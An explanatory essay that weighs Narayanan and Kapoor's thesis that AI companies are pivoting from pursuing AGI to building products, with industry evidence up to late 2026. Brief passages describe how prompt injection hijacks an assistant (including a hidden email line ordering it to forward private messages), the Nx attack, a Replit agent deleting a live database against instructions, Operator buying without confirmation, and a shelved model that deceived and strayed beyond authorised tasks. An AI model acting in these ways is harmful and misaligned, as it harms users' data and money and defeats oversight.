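# Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products

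## What Narayanan and Kapoor claimed in August 2024

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in August 2024 that AI companies had mistaken a capable model for a useful product and were starting to correct the mistake. They published the essay, *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, on 19 August in their newsletter, then called *AI Snake Oil* and now called *AI as Normal Technology*. It came between a June piece on why scaling would run out and a December one on whether AI progress was slowing down.

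Narayanan and Kapoor were responding to concern about AI spending. AI companies were planning to spend about a trillion dollars on hardware and data centers, and had relatively little to show for it. The gap between spending and income was wide enough that many people had begun to talk of a bubble, meaning investment that later earnings will never repay. A gap alone doesn't prove there is a bubble, because a company has to buy chips before it can sell anything that runs on them.

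These products run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and then produce text, code or actions in response to a prompt. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Companies had improved LLMs largely by scaling, which means making the models bigger and using more data and computing power. Many people in the field hoped that scaling would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, describe AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Under looser definitions, AGI need only be able to do most of the cognitive work people do.

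In the start-up world, a product has product-market fit when it meets a need that enough customers have and will pay for. A model can write a sonnet and debug a program but still lack product-market fit if nobody has worked out who would pay for which ability, and in what form.

Narayanan and Kapoor never define "gods". One reader, commenting on the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, asked whether the gods were the founders and their backers or the LLMs. The second reading is much more likely, because the essay contrasts a research lab "focused on a speculative future" with a regular product company. So "gods" roughly means superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, or the AGI that would come before it. "Products" are things like an email assistant or a phone feature, which customers can use without learning how to prompt a model.

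The essay contains four claims, and each could be true without the others:

1. LLMs are so general that companies thought they could skip the search for product-market fit.
2. The companies are now changing course and behaving more like ordinary product companies.
3. This change is good.
4. Organisations will need a decade or more, rather than a year or two, to work generative AI into what they do.

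Narayanan and Kapoor use the generality of AI models to explain how the companies went wrong. When ChatGPT came out, people found many uses for it that nobody had planned. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers wrongly concluded that the model was already a product, as if prompting it to do a task could replace designing a feature for that task. But a product has to work nearly every time for people who don't know how to correct its mistakes, while a demonstration only has to work once for someone who does.

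The title calls the change "Good", but the body never really defends that judgement. A reader can put together a defence from the complaints about annoying features and a hostile public. Another commenter parodied the title, saying that AI pundits were pivoting "from thinking about the future, to not thinking about the future". The comment is a jab, but it identifies a real gap, since someone who expects AGI soon and worries about it would want to know why better phone apps are the thing to be pleased about.

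Narayanan and Kapoor expect two delays, one after the other. Developers first have to overcome five obstacles (cost, reliability, privacy, safety and security, and the user interface), and progress will be slow because these are partly social problems. Organisations then have to fit the resulting tools into existing work and train people to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of forecasts that extrapolate rapid gains in capability, but their argument doesn't depend on that scepticism, because they say the obstacles would remain even if capability did improve fast. Fast and deep integration of AI across the economy would therefore refute the forecast, but a much better model alone would not.

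They also decline to predict whether the bubble will burst. They never say that AGI is impossible or that any company has given up on it.

### Two opposite mistakes

Narayanan and Kapoor say that OpenAI and Anthropic built models and didn't worry about products, while Google and Microsoft "shoved AI into everything in a panicked race" without asking which products would benefit.

Narayanan and Kapoor's only evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic is that OpenAI took six months to release a ChatGPT app for the iPhone and eight to release one for Android. That is slow for a company that owned the most talked-about software in the world, and it is consistent with OpenAI seeing its chatbot as a by-product. But the evidence is weak, because a small staff could explain the delay just as well and there is no similar example for Anthropic.

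Narayanan and Kapoor also believe this neglect helped give the technology its bad reputation. If a company releases a raw model and leaves people to work out what it's for, those who take the trouble will disproportionately be people with a strong motive, including some who mean harm. Everyday users will wait for something easy. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting access to the best models would not reduce misuse. Their explanation is plausible, but it remains a conjecture because they offer no figures on who the early users were.

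Narayanan and Kapoor cite two embarrassments for Microsoft and Google. Sydney, Microsoft's early chatbot, became notorious in February 2023 for declaring its love to one user and threatening others. A year later, Google's Gemini image generator drew historical figures with implausible ethnicities until Google suspended its pictures of people. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute both failures to inadequate testing, which seems right. The examples clearly show haste, but they are little evidence of whether the companies misjudged demand, because people can want a product that was badly tested. Plenty of people wanted a chatbot in their search engine or a tool that makes pictures. The essay's only evidence about demand is its remark that the new features were "occasionally useful and more often annoying".

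The title refers to AI companies in general, but the text describes few of them as pivoting. Google and Microsoft were "slower to learn", and Narayanan and Kapoor guessed that Apple would force them to. Meta already had a plan that made business sense, which was to use AI to fill its social networks with content. That leaves OpenAI as the main company that was pivoting, with Anthropic less far along.

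### From the posts to the essay

Narayanan had been working towards this thesis for three months. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects quotations on his blog, preserved two of the earlier posts. In the one dated 15 May (Willison, 2024), Narayanan welcomed a shift away from "scaling and AGI dreams" and towards companies that attend to cost and to what customers get for their money. He said this is how LLMs become less of a hype and more of a building block for useful everyday tools, a reason the essay later left out. He did not yet mention gods or explain what had gone wrong.

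A post of 16 July, also in Willison (2024), already contained nearly all of the August argument. The points about slow app releases, the panicked race and the neglect of product-market fit appear there in almost the same words, as does the phrase about gods and products.

In July, Narayanan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic both seemed to be turning from research labs into something like regular product companies. In August, he and Kapoor narrowed the claim to OpenAI. They wrote that Anthropic had become the destination for OpenAI researchers who cared more about AGI and felt out of place, "although Anthropic, too, has recognized the need to build products".

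This is probably closer to the truth, and it weakens the thesis. If the people who most want to build AGI move to a rival and continue there, some of the apparent change in aims is only people changing employers. A company can also see the need for products while wanting AGI as much as ever, since products can pay for the research. "From creating gods to building products" implies that companies replaced one aim with the other, but the essay reports that Anthropic added the second to the first. Evidence that a company ships more and better products would support the claim that it added an aim, but would leave open whether it gave up on AGI.

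### The OpenAI board crisis

The boldest evidence comes from OpenAI in November 2023. OpenAI was then a for-profit company controlled by a non-profit board, whose duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit humanity. On 17 November the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within a week he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Narayanan and Kapoor write that, human-interest elements aside, the affair was "fundamentally about the company's shift from creating gods to building products".

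Others had interpreted the firing in much the same way at the time. Three days after it, Willison (2023) wrote that reporting by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel in *The Atlantic* strongly supported the theory of a deep disagreement between commercial speed and cautious progress towards AGI. Hao told Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that the company had attracted both people who loved building products and people who had joined because a non-profit could halt development if necessary. ChatGPT drove them apart, she said, because the product builders saw proof of a huge market and wanted to launch more, while the others saw 100 million people using the system in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, which they thought proved their fears right. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, leaned towards the product builders, and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, towards the worried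 group.

This is the best support for the essay's reading, but it doesn't quite fit. On Hao's account, both camps expected superintelligence to arrive, and they disagreed about how fast to go and how much to fear it. The cautious group wanted to slow down because they thought it was close. They weren't defending the pursuit of AGI against a turn to products, and Altman hadn't renounced AGI. When Hendrix asked whether anyone knew why the board had fired Altman, Hao answered that they had "absolutely no idea".

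The reasons the people involved have since given are mostly about honesty. The board's announcement, quoted by Fortune (2023), said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Emmett Shear, who became interim chief executive that weekend, asked about the board's reasoning before he took the job. Shear (2023) wrote that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety, and that he would not have accepted the job without its support for commercialising the models. He had been in the post for only hours, so he was repeating what the board had told him. Still, the board would have been unlikely to give him that assurance if it had just fired Altman for turning the company towards products.

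In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The firm found that the decision to fire Altman came from a breakdown of trust. It expressly ruled out concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development and the company's finances. A committee of the successor board commissioned the review, and that board wanted to keep Altman, so the findings should be treated with some caution. But the directors who had fired him give a similar account of their motive. One of them, Helen Toner, said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright, as Fortune (2024) reported.

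All of this was public before the essay appeared, and later sworn testimony points the same way. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, covers the 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to three directors before the firing. The memo opens by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. Sutskever conceded that much of his material came second-hand from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He also said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so his discontent dates back to the launch of ChatGPT or earlier, when there was not yet much of a product boom for him to object to.

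More testimony followed in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's candor and his resistance to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). Murati said Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman denied being dishonest.

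Commerce did play a part. Toner said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and one section of Sutskever's memo dealt with an alleged lie about the internal review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Tasha McCauley, another director, testified to growing doubts about whether the board had any meaningful oversight of the for-profit arm. In their 2024 article, Toner and McCauley concluded that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. So one could argue that people would have had less to conceal and fight about without the rush to sell.

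That is a theory about underlying causes, which testimony about motives can't refute. But it is a much weaker claim than "fundamentally about". The witnesses gave as their reasons the same human-interest elements that Narayanan and Kapoor propose to remove.

Most of the thesis, including the explanation about generality and the forecast of a decade, doesn't depend on the OpenAI boardroom crisis. The description of a pivot is weaker without it, because the crisis was the essay's only evidence of a struggle inside a company over its purpose. The remaining evidence that companies were changing their ways in August 2024 is Narayanan and Kapoor's impression of OpenAI and a clause about Anthropic. The dates are also awkward. If the crisis was about the shift, then the shift was well under way by November 2023, only six months after OpenAI released the iPhone app whose lateness is supposed to show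 that the company didn't care about products.

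## The five obstacles between a capable model and a useful product

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of a decade rests partly on five obstacles, which they presented as challenges for consumer products. Later evidence can test these obstacles better than it can settle what happened in OpenAI's boardroom. But much of that evidence concerns companies that use AI to write software, so it applies only indirectly to the essay's consumer examples.

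### Cost

Companies that sell access to a model charge by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They charge more per token for output, which the model generates, than for input, which it processes.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that the price of a given capability had fallen by a factor of over 100 in 18 months. Their footnote compares a GPT-3.5 model at $20 per million tokens with the newer GPT-4o mini at 15 cents, a factor of 133. But 15 cents was only the input price. Output cost 60 cents, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), which makes the fall 33-fold for output. The overall fall exceeds 100-fold only if more than eight in nine tokens are input. But GPT-4o mini was also the better model, so the price of equal capability had fallen further than either ratio, and "over 100" seems fair as a round number.

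Prices for a fixed level of performance have kept falling, though estimates of the rate vary widely. The research group Epoch AI found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year across six benchmarks, including 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a decline of about 5- to 10-fold a year.

The models people buy have not become cheaper nearly as fast, because companies keep replacing them with better ones. In September 2026 OpenAI charged 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output on GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of its three main models. That is only a little less than GPT-4o mini cost two years earlier. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable, cost $10 and $50, a hundred times as much as Luna.

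The essay's example of a cost problem is a chatbot's memory. The model has to process the whole conversation before every reply, so the bill grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, a conversation of 50 exchanges is 25,000 tokens long. But the model will have processed 637,500 tokens in all, which would cost $6.40 on Astra. Developers can now avoid much of this cost by storing text that the model has already processed. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal rate for reusing it, which brings the total in this example below a dollar. The discount is steeper for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, where reused input costs 20 cents per million tokens instead of $8.

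Narayanan and Kapoor had a less obvious reason for expecting cost to go on mattering, which is that a cheaper model can be a more accurate one. LLMs are partly random, so a model that fails at a task may succeed on another try, and a low price buys more tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

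If each independent try has a 0.3 probability of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83%. Accuracy can keep rising over many more tries. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) cites AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested how much of the apparent skill of AI agents came from retrying. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. They compared published agents, which debug their code or reflect on their mistakes, with much simpler methods on 164 short programming problems. One simple method called the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the sample tests, and made the output slightly more random each time. It was about as accurate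 as the best of the published agents. Two of those agents cost over 50% more than the simple method, and a third cost over 50 times more.

The formula assumes that every task has the same chance of success. If a model always solves 30% of tasks and never solves the rest, a million retries leave it at 30%. Somebody or something also has to recognise the successful try. Suppose a checker passes every right answer but also passes a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

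*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.1, this comes to 81%. The number of tries doesn't appear in the formula. More tries make the checker more likely to accept an answer, but they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be right. To reach 99% with the same model, the checker would have to catch all but about one in 230 wrong answers.

Three months after the essay, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this happens with real models. They generated at least 200 solutions per problem, kept those that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and then tested those much more thoroughly. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the first tests but failed the second. Even with unlimited tries, some models could not have matched a single try by the stronger GPT-4o. When the researchers penalized wrong answers,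 because a hidden bug can do more harm than having no program, the best number of tries was often below ten and sometimes zero. The limit need not apply in mathematics, because a program that checks formal proofs accepts no false ones.

This weakens the essay's argument about cost. If ten tries are enough, a hundredfold price cut soon has nowhere to go.

Cost is still a problem, mainly because single runs have become so long. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot, and expects consumption to rise faster than prices fall. *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (Newsroom America, 2026) puts the figure for coding agents at 10 to 50 times. Uber spent its whole AI budget for 2026 by April. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber then capped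 spending at $1,500 per employee a month, while the heaviest-spending businesses were paying around $7,500.

Those bills show that people use the tools, which could be good news for AI companies, but a senior Uber executive also said that the productivity gains weren't clear relative to the expense. By July, customers seemed more interested in price than in the best model, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI had just cut the price of its cheapest model by about 80% and kept the price of its most powerful model the same.

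Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. If so, a model with a higher price per token can cost less per job. Epoch AI has published an argument that high running costs don't last, because the price of any fixed capability drops so quickly. That is probably right for a fixed task, but companies move on to longer tasks as soon as a model can manage them. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that cost might soon stop being a serious obstacle in most applications, which was about right for ordinary chat but hasn't happened yet for long agent runs.

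### Reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, and reliability is how consistently it does so. Narayanan and Kapoor called the two "somewhat orthogonal", meaning that progress on one doesn't necessarily bring progress on the other. They doubted that the techniques that get a system to 90% reliability would get it to 100%.

Plenty of successful machine learning is wrong a good deal of the time. An advertising system only has to guess better than the last one did. But people expect a consumer product to behave like ordinary software, and a travel agent that books the wrong city one time in ten is useless. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If a task has ten steps and the agent gets each right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time. It would need about 99% per step to finish nine tasks in ten. (This assumes that it never notices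 and repairs a mistake, which good agents increasingly do.)

Companies have been quick to claim that they had solved the problem. The essay's example is legal software that vendors advertised as "hallucination-free", meaning it would not make things up. Researchers at Stanford University tested leading products in 2024 and found that they gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Those products ran on models that are now long out of date, so the figures are poor evidence about legal software today, but they show that the advertising greatly overstated the products' reliability at the time.

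An average error rate also doesn't show whether failures are predictable, which users care about. An agent that always succeeds on the same 90% of tasks and one that succeeds on every task 90% of the time both score 90%. A company can find out what the first agent is bad at and give those tasks to a person. The second might grant a refund on Monday and refuse an identical request on Tuesday, and nobody can say in advance which requests it will get wrong. Retrying, however, helps only the second agent, because the first would fail the same tasks again. With a perfect checker, two tries would raise the second agent's success rate to 99%.

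Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these differences in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Narayanan is also an author, so he and Kapoor are testing their own claim. The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two sets of tasks. One was GAIA, 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The other was a simulated airline service desk from the τ-bench benchmark, cut to 26 tasks because many of the originals contained errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

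They scored the results from 0 to 1 on consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's confidence matches its success), and averaged the three into an overall score. They reported safety separately, so that a good average couldn't hide a rare disaster. Safety covers broken rules and the harm done. If an agent completes a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, its consistency of outcome is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first imaginary agent would score 1 and the second 0.64.

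Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives results corrected after several readers found a mistake in an earlier consistency formula. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. On GAIA, two of the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

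The same table shows that more capable agents also tend to be more reliable. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The most accurate agent was also one of the most reliable.

Some of that correlation comes from how the researchers built the measure. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident agent looks more predictable whenever it gets more answers right. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the reliability gap between the top and bottom agents. Consistency correlates much less with accuracy. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten more accurate agents, because it failed so consistently. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger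 model has more ways to attempt a task.

A "small" gain is also hard to define. A rise from 0.69 to 0.87 more than halves the shortfall from a perfect score, though it looks modest beside a rise from 17% to 80% on a scale that measures something different. In *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, a newsletter post about an earlier version of the results, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a straight-line projection would bring perfect reliability in three years. They don't believe it, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

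Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability would not be a separate concern for a perfect model. For agents that work alone where mistakes are serious, they put the threshold at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that LLM-based agents are on course to reach it. People who expect better models to remove the obstacles would dispute that forecast. The tests are also narrow. They included only 26 airline tasks, used one agent design for each benchmark, and covered no model released after May 2026.

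More capable agents are mostly more reliable, so calling capability and reliability "somewhat orthogonal" was too strong. But measurements up to the spring of 2026 support the claim that matters to product builders, which is that a better model won't automatically be dependable enough to run unsupervised.

### Privacy

An assistant that writes good emails has probably learned from emails, and it must read your emails to answer them. Narayanan and Kapoor treat training and access as separate problems. They complained that companies' policies on training were vague. Google, for example, said that it trained its models on public information, and said elsewhere that it might use private data to improve its services.

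Anthropic was the only exception Narayanan and Kapoor knew of. In 2024 it said that it did not train its generative models on users' data without explicit permission, and that it had never yet done so. They admired this but predicted that it would put Anthropic at a disadvantage if the company turned more fully to products. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its terms for consumer accounts, but not for business customers. It asked consumers for permission to train on their chats and coding sessions, with the setting on by default. Users can still refuse, but that default makes for a weak form of explicit permission. The change fits the prediction, since Anthropic is unlikely to have risked annoying its users unless it wanted the data, but it doesn't show that the old policy had lost the company any customers.

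The problem of access to users' data is harder to avoid, because an assistant that knows nothing about its user can't do much. The essay's example is a Microsoft feature that took screenshots of a user's PC every few seconds to give its assistant a memory. Microsoft withdrew it after an outcry and later released it as an option that users must switch on. Keeping the data on the user's device helps, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this isn't a complete answer. They cite Meredith Whittaker's argument that scanning for fraud on a device still gets people used to constant surveillance.

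Privacy can also conflict with safety. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days to check for misuse. It is developing a system that would run the same checks on the customer's own computers.

### Safety and security

Narayanan and Kapoor thought that companies could fix accidental failures such as Gemini's odd historical pictures. They thought no one could build a model that was impossible to misuse, so the defences against misuses such as deepfakes had to lie mostly outside the model. They saw hacking, particularly prompt injection, as the danger companies were neglecting.

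A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something a model reads. An LLM receives its user's request and the contents of a web page or email as one stream of text, and it has no dependable way to tell which parts are instructions and which are material to work on. If an email contains a line telling the assistant to forward the user's private messages, the assistant may do it. Prompt injection can do real damage when an agent can read private files and send messages, whereas with a chatbot the worst result is usually a bad answer.

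High average reliability offers little protection against an attacker, who can choose the input and keep trying. If an agent resists each attempt with 99% probability, the retry formula gives the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. The Princeton measurements leave out deliberate attacks, so an agent that does well on every measurement could still be easy to hijack.

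In August 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor knew of many demonstrations of prompt injection but no attacks on real users. They worried most about a worm that would spread from one person's assistant to the next. In August 2025 attackers slipped malicious code into Nx, a popular tool for building software. The code prompted AI assistants on programmers' machines to search for valuable files. The attackers were already running code on those machines, so this was not strictly prompt injection, and it did not spread between assistants as the worm would. But it showed that attackers can exploit an assistant with broad access to a computer if they can give it instructions.

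### User interface

As long as agents make mistakes, someone has to be able to step in. A chatbot user can just ask for another answer. Supervising an agent that books flights is much harder, because an error costs money and having to approve every click would make the agent pointless.

Coding agents offer the best solution so far. The agent works on a separate copy of the code, runs the tests and shows the programmer the lines it changed. The programmer reviews the finished change instead of watching each step, and can discard it without losing much. The agent only needs to stop and ask before doing something risky, such as deleting files or using the network. Rabanser and colleagues think this human check allowed coding assistants to spread despite their imperfect reliability.

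Checking an agent's work is only as effective as the limits on what the agent can do. Replit's AI agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Having it work on a separate copy, with no access to the real data, would have prevented this. Reviewing also takes time. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of over 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of checking its output.

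An agent would need less supervision if it could tell when it was likely to be wrong and ask for help only then. Agents are still bad at this. In the airline tasks, most models' stated confidence predicted their successes and failures no better than chance, and only two Claude models did modestly better. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic, so a user who has approved fifty harmless actions may not look closely at a dangerous one.

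Flight booking is harder to supervise than code because no test can prove that a holiday is the right one, and a ticket may not be refundable. A sensible design would let the agent search freely but require approval before it pays, though OpenAI's Operator agent once bought something without the confirmation it was supposed to get. An assistant that speaks is even harder to supervise. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined one in a pair of glasses that translates a foreign sign without being asked, and the wearer would have no chance to review the translation before hearing it.

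## What the companies have done since the essay

Despite these obstacles, AI companies have sold a great deal since August 2024. Higher sales support the claim that the companies are pivoting to "building products", but don't show whether they have moved away from "creating gods".

### The turn to products

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, about twelve times its revenue a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half from the previous quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic's total includes the share that cloud companies keep when they resell its models. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warns that this makes comparisons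 with other software companies difficult.

The number of users has grown too. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. (A monthly count is easier to inflate than a weekly one, since one visit a month is enough.)

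OpenAI and Anthropic hired experienced product managers shortly before the essay appeared. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, became Anthropic's chief product officer in May 2024, and Kevin Weil, who had led product teams at Instagram and Twitter, took the same job at OpenAI in June. Narayanan and Kapoor mention neither hire, though both are better evidence of a pivot than a late phone app. In 2025 OpenAI put Fidji Simo, who had been running the grocery-delivery company Instacart, in charge of all its applications.

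In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI launched a web browser, shopping inside ChatGPT and a social app for AI-generated video. In February 2026 it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Less than a year earlier, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman had said "I kind of just don't like ads that much". He also said he had wanted to run an AGI research lab and hadn't expected to end up with a giant consumer internet company. But he chose a site with a billion daily users over the best model when asked which would be worth more in five years.

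The biggest commercial success has been with programmers. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in 2025. Futurum Group reports that Claude Code's annualised revenue (current sales projected over a year) reached $1 billion within six months and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Altman has admitted that OpenAI was badly behind in coding tools but decided to try to catch up with Anthropic, according to The VC Corner's *Sam Altman Says We're Already Living Inside the Singularity*.

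OpenAI's pursuit of business customers seems to have worked. Its sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026) puts them at just over half of all revenue and credits coding tools, among other things. If both reports are right, businesses supplied roughly three-quarters of revenue growth in that period. The growth may not last, since OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

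Anthropic seems to have found product-market fit. According to Rijo, more than 11,900 customers each paid it at least $100,000 over the past year, and about 250 of those paid more than $10 million. Anthropic reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers it had a year ago now spend about nine times as much.

This success doesn't fit the essay's diagnosis very well, though. Claude Code began as a text window where programmers typed requests to a general model, which is fairly close to the do-it-yourself approach Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. When Stratechery asked Altman in March 2025 whether coding agents needed a better product or a better model, he answered "Model problem." He was probably mostly right, since the agents became popular as the models improved. Design still mattered, because the agents would have been much less useful if programmers couldn't inspect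 and undo their changes.

### Apple's slow approach

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor guessed that Apple's "slow and thoughtful approach" would appeal to users and force Google and Microsoft to change. Apple had just announced Apple Intelligence, a set of features including notification summaries and a new version of its voice assistant, Siri, which was supposed to draw on a user's messages and calendar and act inside apps.

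Apple released the first Apple Intelligence features in October 2024. In January 2025 it had to suspend its summaries of news alerts after the BBC complained that one included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, who was awaiting trial for murder, had shot himself. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticized Google and Microsoft for the same sort of blunder, caused by inadequate testing. In March 2025 Apple postponed the new Siri, which it had already been advertising, and its executives later explained that the first version wasn't good enough to ship. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini.

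Apple became Google's customer instead of forcing it to change. In March 2026, Microsoft promised to remove some buttons for its Copilot assistant from Windows. This is the kind of change Narayanan and Kapoor wanted, but Microsoft was responding to complaints from Windows users, not to competition from Apple.

Apple's record iPhone sales at the end of 2025 are only weak support for the other half of the guess. Customers evidently didn't mind waiting for a better Siri. But this shows that people will buy a good phone without much AI in it, and is little evidence of whether they liked Apple's AI. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned that some critics thought even Apple was going too fast. The critics were right, since Apple had announced an assistant it couldn't yet build.

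### What happened to the older aim

Altman has never said that OpenAI gave up on AGI. In *Reflections*, a January 2025 blog post, he wrote that the company was turning its aim beyond AGI to superintelligence, and added: "We love our current products, but we are here for the glorious future." Two months later, he told Stratechery that the mission of building beneficial AGI had stayed "completely consistent". The VC Corner reports that he said on a podcast in 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning a period when AI rapidly transforms the world.

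Statements like these are easy to make, and an executive who needs to raise billions has good reason to make them. Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing are better evidence, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its legal purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That is vague enough to cover almost anything, but in November Anthropic added a more specific warning, which Rijo quotes, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress.

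Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, read the original filing closely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also thinks the company was trying to sound as normal as possible. If he is right, it's telling that the filing includes such a plan at all, although investors in an AI company may well find it attractive.

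Anthropic says Claude already writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its own software, according to SmarterX. Writing code is only part of research, so this is still far from fully automating AI research. In October 2025, Altman announced OpenAI's goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Other companies have moved toward building superintelligence, the opposite of the pivot in the essay's title. Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, two months before the essay, and said the company would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. Meta and Microsoft had already seemed focused on products when the essay appeared, but both later formed superintelligence teams. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence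 Labs in June 2025 under Alexandr Wang, whom it had recruited as part of a $14.3 billion investment in his company, Scale AI. Microsoft formed its team that November.

Companies have also held back models they could have sold. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due out in October, because it fell short in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what people intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

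The OpenAI case is weak evidence that these aren't ordinary product companies. The reported faults included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, and a sensible company wouldn't sell an agent with those faults, whatever its view of superintelligence. Mythos is stronger evidence, since the problem was that the model was too capable, but by June Anthropic was selling a model of the same class with extra safeguards.

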